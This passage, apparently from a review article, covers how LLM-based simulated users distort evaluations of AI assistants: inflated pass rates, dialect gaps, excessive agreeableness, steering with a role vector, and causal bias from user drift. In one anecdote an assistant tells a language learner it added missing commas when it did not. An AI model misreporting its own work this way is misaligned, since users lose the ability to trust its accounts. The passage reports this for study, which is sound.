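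Later specialized models did better. Phan and colleagues used a version of the index that leaves out the survey. People score 91.8 on this version. Their simulator, MIMESIS, scored 80.2, and an earlier trained simulator, Osim-8B, scored 80.4. GPT-5.5, the best of the three frontier models they tested, scored 76.7.

A simulator can match people's outcomes without behaving like them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same calibration error as the human groups, although its style score was one of the lowest. GPT-5.1 behaved much more like a person but estimated the agent's success rate less accurately. A developer who only wants to estimate a pass rate might prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, despite its much lower index.

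### What simulated customers do to test scores

The GPT-5.2 agent passed 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The simulated customers give the necessary details early, stay cooperative when the agent makes a mistake and rarely lose patience, which makes the agent's job easier. The agent did worse with the four specialized simulators than with people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' trouble following the instructions, and don't think the simulated customers were more realistic.

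Phan and colleagues report a larger gap with newer models. A GPT-5.5 agent had a pass rate of 63.6% with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. These simulators therefore overstated the pass rate by about 20 points. Two small Qwen models with no simulator training understated it by about 15 points. All the trained simulators came within 10.3 points of the pass rate with real users.

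The size of this gap is uncertain, however, because Phan and colleagues probably reused the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected with a GPT-5.2 agent. The human pass rate and the human reference scores for the four kinds of behaviour are identical in both studies. If the conversations were reused, part of the 19-to-21-point difference comes from the stronger agent rather than from the simulated users.

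An agent's test score can change when a developer switches simulators. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 shopping tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model playing the customer. The pass rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. A developer who switched from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet between two versions of an agent could mistake the nine-point rise for an improvement in the agent. The researchers note that newer models may have seen the tasks during training, which could account for some of the difference.

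They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many times out of five the agent had passed with a customer simulated by GPT-4o. With American participants, the agent passed 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the simulated customer. With people, it passed 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never passed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had passed three times out of five.

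Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Part of this pattern is probably chance, because they used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to measure the simulated pass rate. An agent with a true pass rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. It would then tend to do better in a new set of runs, even with the same simulator.

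Their comparison between groups of people does not have this problem, since every group drew on the same 18 tasks. The agent passed 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly speak Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the pass rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the pass rate was between 43.5% and 46.2% in India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

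Tests with the simulated customer produce a single pass rate for each task, which cannot be right for both speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would not learn that the agent serves one group worse.

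Simulated and human conversations also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. Customers had, for instance, misunderstood something or made only part of the request. A developer who relied on simulated conversations would therefore work on the agent's mistakes and might neglect how well it recovers from the customer's mistakes.

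Rewriting the simulator's instructions does not reliably fix these problems. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, the calibration error fell for AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans, but rose for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

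### Why a stronger assistant need not be a better user

General ability was a poor predictor of realism among the simulators Zhou and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 compared with 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The GPT models were an exception, with scores rising from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

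Assistant training rewards completeness and clarity, so a capable model that plays the keyboard customer will remember his condition and state it precisely. A person may skim the instruction, forget the condition, or mention it only after the agent has ordered the wrong keyboard. A more capable model is less likely to make these mistakes, unless it has also learned when people make them. Training for helpfulness also biases the model towards agreeableness, which the next section covers.

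A strong model may also know too much to imitate a user well. Phan and colleagues describe a conversation in which an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas to their sentences, but the corrected sentences did not contain them. The learner thanked it and carried on chatting. When Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the learner, all three questioned the inconsistency. Objecting was reasonable, but it was a poor prediction of what this learner would do. A developer who relied on these simulators would expect learners to catch the assistant's false explanations.

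Simulators still need to be capable enough to keep track of the customer's request, or they are unrealistic in a different way. GPT-3.5-turbo had by far the largest calibration error of the 31, at 0.339, and the agent failed much more often with the two small Qwen models than with people.

### How far to trust the yardsticks

The human conversations in both studies come from paid role-players. Someone playing a customer who wants to return an air purifier loses nothing if the return fails, so she might give up sooner than a real customer, or stay calmer. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-5 screen the conversations and survey answers for careless work, and kept only those it accepted. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, but one of the researchers considered six of those acceptable. The screening may therefore have removed some genuine but odd behaviour.

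Word counts are a crude measure of behaviour. The score for error reactions counts frustration and changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The agreement formula also gives very low scores for small differences in rare behaviour. In the 50-task experiment, people asked clarifying questions in 0.8% of their messages, while GPT-5-mini with its usual prompt asked none. That difference gives an agreement of 0, whereas the 33-point difference in politeness gives 40. Because the formula compares averages, it also cannot detect a lack of variety. Identical customers who are each polite 15% of the time score the same as a mixed population with that average.

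The pass rate often disagrees with people's own judgments of success, so a simulator could match the human pass rate perfectly without reproducing how satisfied people are. In the survey, people said that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. They also described a third of the passes as failures or only partial successes. The program may wrongly reject a reasonable alternative solution, and a satisfied customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record.

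Using a language model to supply the opinions doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Judges that assess the simulators are also inconsistent. In another comparison by Phan and colleagues, a judge rated Claude Opus 5's writing style as closer to real users' than MIMESIS's, but found MIMESIS slightly harder to detect when it had to pick out the simulated conversation.

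### Ranking assistants with a biased simulator

A biased simulator may still rank assistants correctly if its bias is the same for all of them. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine assistants. The workers chose a mathematics problem to get help with or a document to write, and afterwards rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

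The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings. A value of 1 means they give the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The plain simulator received the task and some background, and reasoned before each message. The other simulator also received a profile of the user. For each task, the table shows the type of profile that worked best in the middle row, where the researchers split each assistant's conversations by problem difficulty or document type.

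| Ratings compared | Maths, plain | Maths, profile | Documents, plain | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups of conversations | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

In maths tutoring, the plain simulator ranked the nine assistants almost exactly as people did (0.97), even though its messages were not at all realistic, averaging 90 words to people's 16. Adding a profile made the messages more lifelike but did not improve the ranking (0.88), although with only nine assistants that difference amounts to a few swapped places. Dou and colleagues also found that the simulators with the most realistic messages did not always give the ratings closest to people's.

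The simulated and real rankings for document writing matched poorly, but there was little to rank, since people gave seven of the nine assistants average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82. The plain simulator did give the weak ones lower ratings, and an ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, was 0.92. Simulated users can thus separate good assistants from bad ones, but this experiment gives no reason to trust them to rank assistants of similar quality.

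The top row matters most for predicting how one person will react, and agreement there is weak. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because people differ. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction were more than a point apart 42% of the time. The researchers also derived each profile from the same conversation the simulator would re-enact, which a developer could not do for a new user.

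A simulator's bias does not cancel out, however, if it helps some assistants more than others. The bias is most harmful when the assistants differ in a skill that the simulator makes unnecessary. Suppose one assistant asks the meal-kit founder where her two-year figure comes from, and another never asks. If the simulated founder describes her customer survey in her first message, both assistants get the same information and may score the same. A real founder who mentions the survey only when asked would reveal the difference between them.

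Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks, some easy and some hard, with people to see whether the ranking holds. Dou and colleagues paid $5.33 to $6.50 for each human conversation and at most 17 cents for each simulated one. At those prices, a developer could afford thousands of simulated conversations, plus a few hundred with people to check them.

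## Why simulated users are too agreeable

If the assistant bluntly tells the meal-kit founder that her plan will fail, a simulated founder may thank it for the honest feedback and ask for help with a new version, whereas the real founder would argue or close the window. Researchers call a language model sycophantic when it goes along with what people say at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic simulator plays the user, so it goes along with the assistant instead. This makes planning difficult, because the assistant can't use the simulated founder's reactions to choose between replies if she accepts praise, criticism and questions with equal gratitude.

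The usual explanation is that prompting a model to play a user does not undo its training as a helpful assistant. Kang and colleagues found that base models write more like real users, which fits this explanation.

### The user's role inside the model

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the assistant's character in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes text. They took 720 real conversations between people and assistants and had the model Qwen 3.5 9B write reflections on each one, some from the user's point of view and some from the assistant's. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other:

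v = average over conversations d of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

Here h(d, user) stands for the activations at a chosen layer as the model begins the user's reflection on conversation d. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so its topic and wording largely cancel out, leaving the role vector v. Steering means adding v to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the model towards the user's role, or subtracting v, which pushes it towards the assistant's.

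The researchers also extracted directions for 20 traits that people associate with assistants. Most pointed away from the user's role, and "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" did so most strongly. But "patient" and "deferential" pointed slightly towards it, and all the similarities were modest, so the role vector does not simply measure how nice a speaker is.

Steering changed how the model wrote. In one test, it had to request help with flat-pack furniture without being told to act as a user. It said hello and asked for guidance in two short sentences when steered towards the user's role. When steered in the opposite direction, it told the assistant to check the parts against the diagram, align the joints and explain how far to tighten the fasteners. Thirty people rated a sample of such requests, and the average score for sounding like a user rose from 2.23 out of 5 without steering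 to 3.77 at the strongest setting. Some of this gain may be superficial, because the steered model also copied more of its wording from the task description.

Steering made the model predict more exits but did not make it better at predicting when users would leave. Jeong and colleagues gave it 735 real conversations, each eight exchanges long, and asked after every assistant reply whether the user would now stop. With steering, the share of conversations in which it predicted an exit rose from 48% to 67%. But the real users had all stayed for eight exchanges, so most of the added exits came too early. The model predicted the right moment 4.4% of the time, both without steering and at the strongest setting. Steering also made it worse at distinguishing satisfied users from those the assistant had failed. The predicted exit rate rose from 27% to 56% for satisfied users and from 52% to 69%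 for the others.

In long simulated conversations, the activations also drifted away from the user's role, so a simulator that is convincing at first may later act more like an assistant. These experiments show that the direction affects behaviour, mainly in one fairly small model. They don't show that assistant training created the direction, because the researchers did not extract the same direction from a base model.

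### Personas that make a model more or less agreeable

The persona in the prompt also affects how agreeable a simulated user is. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 small models play them. Each model first filled in a 40-item personality questionnaire as each persona, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. It then answered 4,950 messages in which someone stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

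In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed more often, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.87. In GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, the correlation was −0.48. The same nine models agreed less on average when playing a persona than when answering as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.36 (out of 1) as an assistant and 0.05 on average across the personas. Role-play therefore doesn't by itself make a model sycophantic, and the right persona description can make it less sycophantic.

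Shah and colleagues tested characters in the chatbot's position, with a user asking them to agree. Their result applies to simulated users only by analogy, but it is still worrying. A developer who describes the founder as "warm and open to feedback" has partly decided how she will take criticism before the assistant replies.

People's reactions also depend on more than their personality. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares 2,000 simulated conversations with a study of real participants, in situations where the AI and the person had different goals. The simulations reproduced personality types fairly well but seemed to underestimate how strongly people respond to the character traits they can see in the AI.

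### Customers who lose interest

The role-players in the τ-bench studies were following instructions about what to want, so they could not decide that a return wasn't worth the trouble. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) instead studied people making their own decisions, using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment, and Chen cut those off at the moment of payment so that later messages would not reveal the outcome.

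The comparison uses matched prefixes. Chen picked three points in each conversation, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the customer's messages. At each point, the simulator received the real conversation so far and a profile of the family, and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then assigned the real message and the simulated one to stages on the way to a purchase: resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4). The depth bias is the difference:

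D = stage of simulated message − stage of real message

In one case, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent answered "Busy", so D = 3 − 0 = 3. Both messages follow the same history, so the sales agent cannot have treated one customer better than the other. If the labelling model scores both messages too high or too low by the same amount, the error cancels. Chen averaged D over each conversation and compared the customers who eventually paid with those who did not.

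When Claude played the parent in 374 of the conversations, the average bias was +0.09 for buyers and +0.40 for non-buyers. Real non-buyers were resisting in 25.1% of their messages and considering a purchase in 21.9%, while simulated ones were resisting in 13.5% and considering a purchase in 40.1%. Both were at the deciding stage in 4.3% of messages, so the simulator did not invent purchases. It replaced refusals with interest, which Chen calls the disengagement deficit. The gap in bias between buyers and non-buyers was about the same when a DeepSeek model was the simulator, and slightly larger when a DeepSeek model did the labelling.

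The close match for buyers holds only on average. Simulated buyers were considering a purchase in 46.6% of their messages, compared with 33.7% for real buyers.

The errors were largest after sales pressure. After a pitch, 75.2% of simulated customers were considering a purchase, compared with 45.3% of real ones. After a neutral question, the shares were 4.7% and 3.5%. A company that tested its sales agent on these simulated customers would greatly overestimate how well a pitch works.

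Chen measured interest and resistance in messages that customers actually sent. Customers who stopped replying left no message to compare, so the study provides little evidence about silence, despite its title. It also covers only one service in one country, where parents may refuse politely and indirectly. A language model, rather than a person, judged every stage.

### Why permission to lose interest was not enough

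An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator that the customer may be bored, impatient or evasive, or may not reply at all. Chen tried this on 200 conversations. The table shows the average depth bias for each simulator.

| Simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | +0.43 | +0.10 | 0.33 |
| Claude, with permission to lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

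The permission lowered the simulated customers' interest by about the same amount in each group, 0.30 of a stage for non-buyers and 0.28 for buyers. Simulated non-buyers became nearly as reluctant as real ones, while simulated buyers became too reluctant. Across both groups, the average bias fell from +0.24 to −0.04, so a developer who checked only this average would wrongly think the problem was solved. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be. The simulator had been told that customers sometimes lose interest, but not how to recognize which ones.

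This conclusion is too strong, because even the best possible simulator would show a gap. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to say "Busy" and leave, and the other is about to ask the price and eventually pay. The best possible simulator would give each answer half the time. On Chen's scale, its average stage would be 1.5, which is 1.5 too high for the parent who leaves and 1.5 too low for the one who pays. The simulator would have a gap of 3 without making any avoidable error.

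A perfect simulator's bias should instead average zero over all customers in their real proportions. Chen's samples contained roughly equal numbers of buyers and non-buyers, but only 28% of customers in the full data paid. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives Claude an average bias of about +0.31 with the ordinary prompt and +0.02 with permission to lose interest. The ordinary simulator was clearly too keen. The one with permission may have been much better than Chen suggests, or it may have scattered refusals at random, since both would produce figures like these. Grouping customers by what they had already said, such as curt answers or questions about the price, would show which is true, because the simulator is given that information but not whether the customer will pay.

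### Disputing more and leaving less

Some simulated users disagree more often than real users do, so they are not simply too nice. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared five recent simulators with real users in WildChat conversations where the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's view. Four of the simulators disputed the assistant's answer 13 to 26 percentage points more often than the real users did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5 points less often. Yet the simulators rarely stopped replying, and they never changed the subject, as real users did in 6% to 10% of their messages. The prompt probably discouraged the simulators from changing the subject.

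One of the argumentative simulators, a GPT model, also acknowledged what the assistant had said unusually often, in 16% of its messages after a challenge and 26% after an endorsement, compared with 2% and 6% for real users. Huang found that it mainly disputed claims it judged to be wrong, like the simulated language learners who noticed that the promised commas were missing. A model can have both the assistant's habit of correcting errors and its habit of being pleasant, which make a simulated user too critical and too appreciative at the same time.

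*ECom-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, varies the simulated customer's anger and impatience separately. With a calm, patient customer who wrote clearly, the agent succeeded 58.3% of the time. Making the customer angry lowered this to 55.0%, and making the customer impatient but calm lowered it to 48.1%. The experiment used only 20 tasks, chosen because their results depended heavily on the persona, so the exact figures mean little. But they illustrate that making a simulated customer angrier does not necessarily make the test harder.

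A single score for agreeableness would hide these differences. The simulated founder might dispute the criticism more than the real one would, but keep her temper for longer and never leave. Her never leaving could be the most serious error if an assistant uses the simulator to choose between replies. If real founders often close the window after blunt criticism, a simulator that always replies will make blunt criticism look safer than it is. Developers therefore need to measure separately how often users dispute a claim, how much delay or failure they tolerate, and how often they leave.

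### Simulators that get in the way

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds difficult behaviour into the simulator. It starts with a cooperative simulated customer and adds one of four behaviours: asking for services the agent can't provide, wandering off topic, losing patience, or sending abrupt or unfinished messages. Separate language-model modules control when each behaviour appears. An impatient customer may become angry when the agent reports a failure or still hasn't solved the problem after receiving all the information it needs. Each disappointment makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical.

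These customers exposed weaknesses that the cooperative ones had not. Wandering off topic lowered success rates the most, by a relative average of 29% for five agents across two tests. Impatience barely affected the strongest agent, but it led several others to apologize so often that they ran out of steps. Nine human judges preferred the simulator to one whose prompt simply described the difficult behaviours in about 70% of comparisons.

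The simulated customers in Shim and colleagues' study always supply every detail the agent needs. The researchers discarded and reran any conversation in which a detail was missing, so that any failure would be the agent's fault. This makes the test fair to the agent, but it also makes the customers unrealistic, because they may shout and threaten but never give up.

Handwritten behaviours also reflect what designers expect of difficult people. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), a language model repeatedly edits a program that writes personas, so that the simulated customers resemble real ones. The program scores higher when a classifier mistakes its conversations for human ones and when its personas cover the range of real behaviour. For customer service, the human examples were the conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. The search produced personas such as a distracted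 commuter and a privacy-conscious sceptic who gives one detail at a time. The results were about as realistic when the search began with only polite, trusting and patient traits, which suggests that the difficult behaviour came from the data rather than the initial traits.

Human judges took 80.4% of these simulated customers for people, compared with 46.5% of the standard ones and 80.0% of real people. The researchers also trained one agent partly on conversations with the new customers and another only on conversations with standard ones. In 239 chats with 36 real participants, the first agent completed 36.4% of tasks and the second 29.5%, a difference that could be chance. The first agent took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6% for the second. The participants were role-playing with suggestions on the screen, so neither result measures how the agents would do with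 customers who could leave.

### Information that the assistant has to earn

A different approach makes the user's openness depend on how the assistant behaves. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that offer emotional support, uses a simulated user with a hidden "disclosure gate". Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, give the full rules. Each persona has a list of things the user might reveal, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. The simulated user's trust has five levels:

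- opening: where every conversation starts
- asked or natural: the chatbot has asked a relevant open question, or the topic has come up by itself
- felt heard: it has named a feeling accurately, without judging it or burying it in advice
- felt safe: it has kept this up for at least two exchanges in a row
- deep trust: it has also responded well to a feeling the user revealed

The first two levels allow only surface facts, the next two allow feelings, and the last allows vulnerabilities. Suppose the founder's list contains her customer survey, her fear of failing, and the fact that she has already told her family she is leaving her job. She could mention the survey if the assistant asked about the two-year figure. She would admit her fear only if the assistant showed that it understood her, and even then she might not.

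If the chatbot judges or lectures, the user's trust drops one level and the user avoids the subject with an evasive remark. A bland reply drops trust to the second level if it was higher. At the top two levels, a bland reply therefore lowers trust more than a lecture does, which seems unlikely to be how people behave.

Training made the simulated users' openness depend on how the chatbot behaved, as intended. Liu and colleagues had each persona talk to a considerate chatbot and to one that touched on the subjects most likely to make the user withdraw. They counted the personas that revealed feelings only to the considerate one, subtracted those that did the reverse, and divided by the total. In English, an older model scored 0.14 before training and 0.68 after. Almost all of the effect came from conversations that the researchers had generated to follow the rules. On Chinese data, a model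 trained on these conversations scored 0.61, compared with 0.08 for one trained only on real conversations. The real conversations contained few examples to learn from, since raters considered the chatbot's behaviour good in only 2.28% of them.

A simulator can also withhold information because it loses track of its task. Gul and colleagues found that UserLM-8B didn't state all its requirements at the start, as prompted assistants tend to, but it had communicated only 68% of them by the end. A low disclosure rate is therefore poor evidence that a simulator withholds information as a real user would. Liu and colleagues measure the difference between how much a simulator discloses to a good chatbot and to a bad one, which is better evidence because forgetfulness should affect both conversations alike.

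It is less certain whether real people follow the gate's rules. When human judges saw a real message next to a simulated one, they mistook the simulated one for the real one 37.8% of the time, so they could usually tell the two apart. In 999 real conversations, deep disclosures tended to come after the chatbot had met the conditions, but meeting them did not reliably predict how much a person would eventually reveal. An apparent link shrank to less than a third and was no longer statistically significant when the judging model assessed the chatbot and the user in separate calls. Some people also confide in an AI more readily than in another person, and a simulator that confides only after the chatbot meets the conditions would miss them.

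## Predicting the difference between two replies

An assistant choosing between praising the meal-kit plan and questioning it needs effect fidelity, an accurate estimate of how much its choice changes the number of founders who resign. Statisticians call this change the average treatment effect. If Y is 1 when the founder decides to resign and 0 when she doesn't, the effect of questioning the plan instead of praising it is:

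effect = E[Y(question) − Y(praise)]

E stands for the average over all users in her position. A developer can estimate this by showing both replies to the same simulated founder, which is impossible with a real one. But the estimate can be badly wrong even when every simulated answer looks realistic. For instance, Chen's simulated parents overstated customers' interest mainly after a sales pitch, so the simulation exaggerated the pitch's effect.

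### When the reply changes the user

Lin and colleagues illustrate user drift with two health-coaching assistants, one that talks about training in technical terms and one that talks about it in general terms. The simulator's persona is "a 30-year-old man", which doesn't indicate whether he exercises seriously, so the model has to infer everything else about him from the conversation. In the text it learned from, people who have technical conversations about training are often athletes, so the simulated user tends to become an athlete when talking to the technical assistant.

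Suppose that the style of the reply makes no difference to anyone. Athletes rate both assistants 6 out of 10, and everyone else rates both 8. If the simulated man turns out to be an athlete in 70% of the technical conversations and 30% of the general ones, the average ratings are:

technical: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6

general: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

The developer would conclude that technical language lowers the rating by 0.8, although the true effect is zero. Running more simulations would not help, because the two groups of simulated users would still differ.

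To state the problem in general, let L be the attributes in the persona and x everything else about the user, such as whether he is an athlete. A randomized experiment with real people estimates the interventional expectation, the average outcome when the experimenter imposes reply a:

E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | L)

The simulator produces the observational expectation, the average outcome among the sort of people who tend to receive reply a:

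E[Y | a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L)

Only the last factor differs between replies. A real user's traits exist before the assistant writes anything, so P(x | L) is the same for every reply. A language model processes the persona and then the reply before it fills in the user's remaining traits, so the reply can change traits the user is supposed to have had before the conversation began.

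Lin and colleagues show that the simulated effect equals the true effect plus a selection bias, which is the difference in outcomes that comes only from having different users. In the coaching example, the whole −0.8 is bias. The same bias could hide a real effect. If technical language raised everyone's rating by 0.8, both averages would be 7.4 and the developer would see no difference.

Similarly, a blunt reply could lead the simulator to portray the meal-kit founder as someone who had asked for frank feedback, and the simulated founder would then take it well.

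### Asking about things the reply cannot change

A developer can ask about some of the unstated traits that a simulated user has acquired, though nobody can observe them all. A negative control outcome is a fact about the user that the reply could not have changed, such as whether the founder has started a business before. The developer asks about this fact after one reply, in a separate branch so that the question doesn't influence the main result, and then does the same after the other reply. If the answers differ, the replies have produced different users.

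Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · Σ_z |P(z | a₁, L) − P(z | a₀, L)|

Here z runs over the possible answers, and a₁ and a₀ are the two replies. The distance is 0 if both replies lead to the same answers in the same proportions, and 1 if they never lead to the same answer. Asking the simulated man whether he is a serious athlete would give a distance of ½ · (|0.7 − 0.3| + |0.3 − 0.7|) = 0.4.

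Chance alone keeps the measured distance above 0. If a yes-or-no question splits evenly and there are 30 answers after each reply, the distance would average about 0.10 even without drift. A developer can find the right baseline by comparing two batches of answers that follow the same reply.

Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings. In one, simulated survey respondents read a statement arguing for or against making border security a priority, then said how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In the other two, simulated users discussed a book or a film with an assistant told to speak well or badly of it, then said how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions covered race, citizenship, political party and ideology, among other things, and for most models the answers differed substantially between conditions.

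The researchers suspect that stronger models drift more because they are better at guessing who would be having a given conversation. The evidence for this is mixed. Two of the weakest models drifted very little when discussing films, but the smallest model of all, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most in the survey.

The test's reliability depends on its questions. A user's race may have so little to do with taste in books that it stays constant while more relevant traits drift, so a question about race would miss the change. Other questions can suggest drift where there is none. Some of the survey's controls asked how much priority the government should give to problems such as terrorism, and a statement about border security might change a real person's answer. Questions about facts settled before the conversation, such as the founder's work history, are safer.

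### Pinning down the relevant attributes

The obvious remedy is to specify more of the persona. Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about a missing attribute after each of the two replies, pool the answers, draw one at random and add it to the persona. Both conversations then restart with the longer description. In the coaching example, half of the simulated men would be athletes whichever assistant they met, so both styles would get an average rating of 7 and the false effect would disappear. The procedure adds a couple of attributes at a time and stops when the distance on the control questions is small enough.

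Longer descriptions did not always help. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift in several models. Adding religion reduced it in many cases, and adding questions written for the topic, such as whether the respondent worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, reduced it further. GPT-OSS 20B barely improved in the book and film conversations. Simulator builders usually describe users by general demographics. These results suggest that such descriptions can make comparisons between replies less reliable unless they also include attributes relevant to the decision. For the founder, these might be whether she asked for frank feedback and whether she has already told her employer.

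The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that the original estimates were somewhat biased. Lin and colleagues did not run the same experiments with people, so the study can't show that the final estimates are right. The method also makes the two groups of simulated users similar to each other, but it doesn't make them representative of a real population. If technical language pleased athletes and annoyed everyone else, groups that were each half athletes would still give the wrong average effect for a population with few athletes.

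### Accurate answers and inaccurate effects

Li and Ji based their finding of a weak link between realistic answers and accurate effects mainly on a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The original researchers randomly gave each participant one of 11 interventions or none. For example, some participants read about the scientific consensus, and others wrote a letter to a future generation. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants showed action by doing a task that paid for up to eight trees.

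Three language models received each participant's profile and the text of the intervention, then predicted the answers. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two simple regressions that used the same background information. The table shows average errors in points.

| Error | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| On one person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| On the effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

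The language models had 1.07 times the regressions' error on individual answers, but 2.10 times their error on effects. This comparison favours the regressions, because Li and Ji fitted them separately to each group of participants, including those who had received an intervention, so their data already included the effects. The result therefore doesn't show that regressions would do better on a new message. It shows that two methods can predict individual answers with similar accuracy even when one estimates effects far more accurately.

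People's views on climate differ from one another much more than a single message changes them. A simulator given everyone's existing views but not the message would therefore make small errors on individual answers but miss every effect of the message.

Li and Ji also compared several prompts using only participants who had received no intervention, as a developer without experimental results would have to. The most realistic prompt, which showed the model six real answers from similar people, had the lowest answer error for all three models. But when they applied it to the whole experiment, the error in predicted effects rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome, even though the six examples came from people in the same experimental group as the person being simulated. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A developer selecting for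 realism would not reliably have chosen another prompt that lowered the effect error in eight of the nine combinations. That prompt told the model to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and sense of obligation.

Realism was no better a guide to where the simulator could be trusted. Across countries, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

Effects on action were especially hard to predict. In the human data, belief in climate change was nearly unrelated to action, with a correlation of 0.11. In one model's answers, the correlation was 0.39 without the reasoning prompt and 0.75 with it. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue against climate action, the simulated attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the simulated actions followed no clear pattern. The models seem to predict actions as if people act on what they believe. A simulator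 might therefore predict that a founder who accepts that her two-year figure is weak will keep her job, when a real founder might agree with the criticism and resign anyway.

These errors may be larger or smaller in current simulators. Li and Ji used small models that were already old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) and did not train them for the task. The participants were also answering surveys, not talking to an assistant. Li and Ji cite other studies in which simulations got the direction and ranking of effects right but exaggerated their size.

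### Reactions to being challenged

Huang tested newer models on real chats. As the previous section described, most of the simulators disputed the assistant's answers more often overall than real users did. Huang's main question was whether users dispute answers more often when the assistant challenges them than when it agrees, and whether simulators reproduce that difference.

The main sample contained 855 WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged a position that the user had stated, and 922 in which it had endorsed one. The simulator saw the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then labelled each real and simulated message as pushback or not. The stance gap is:

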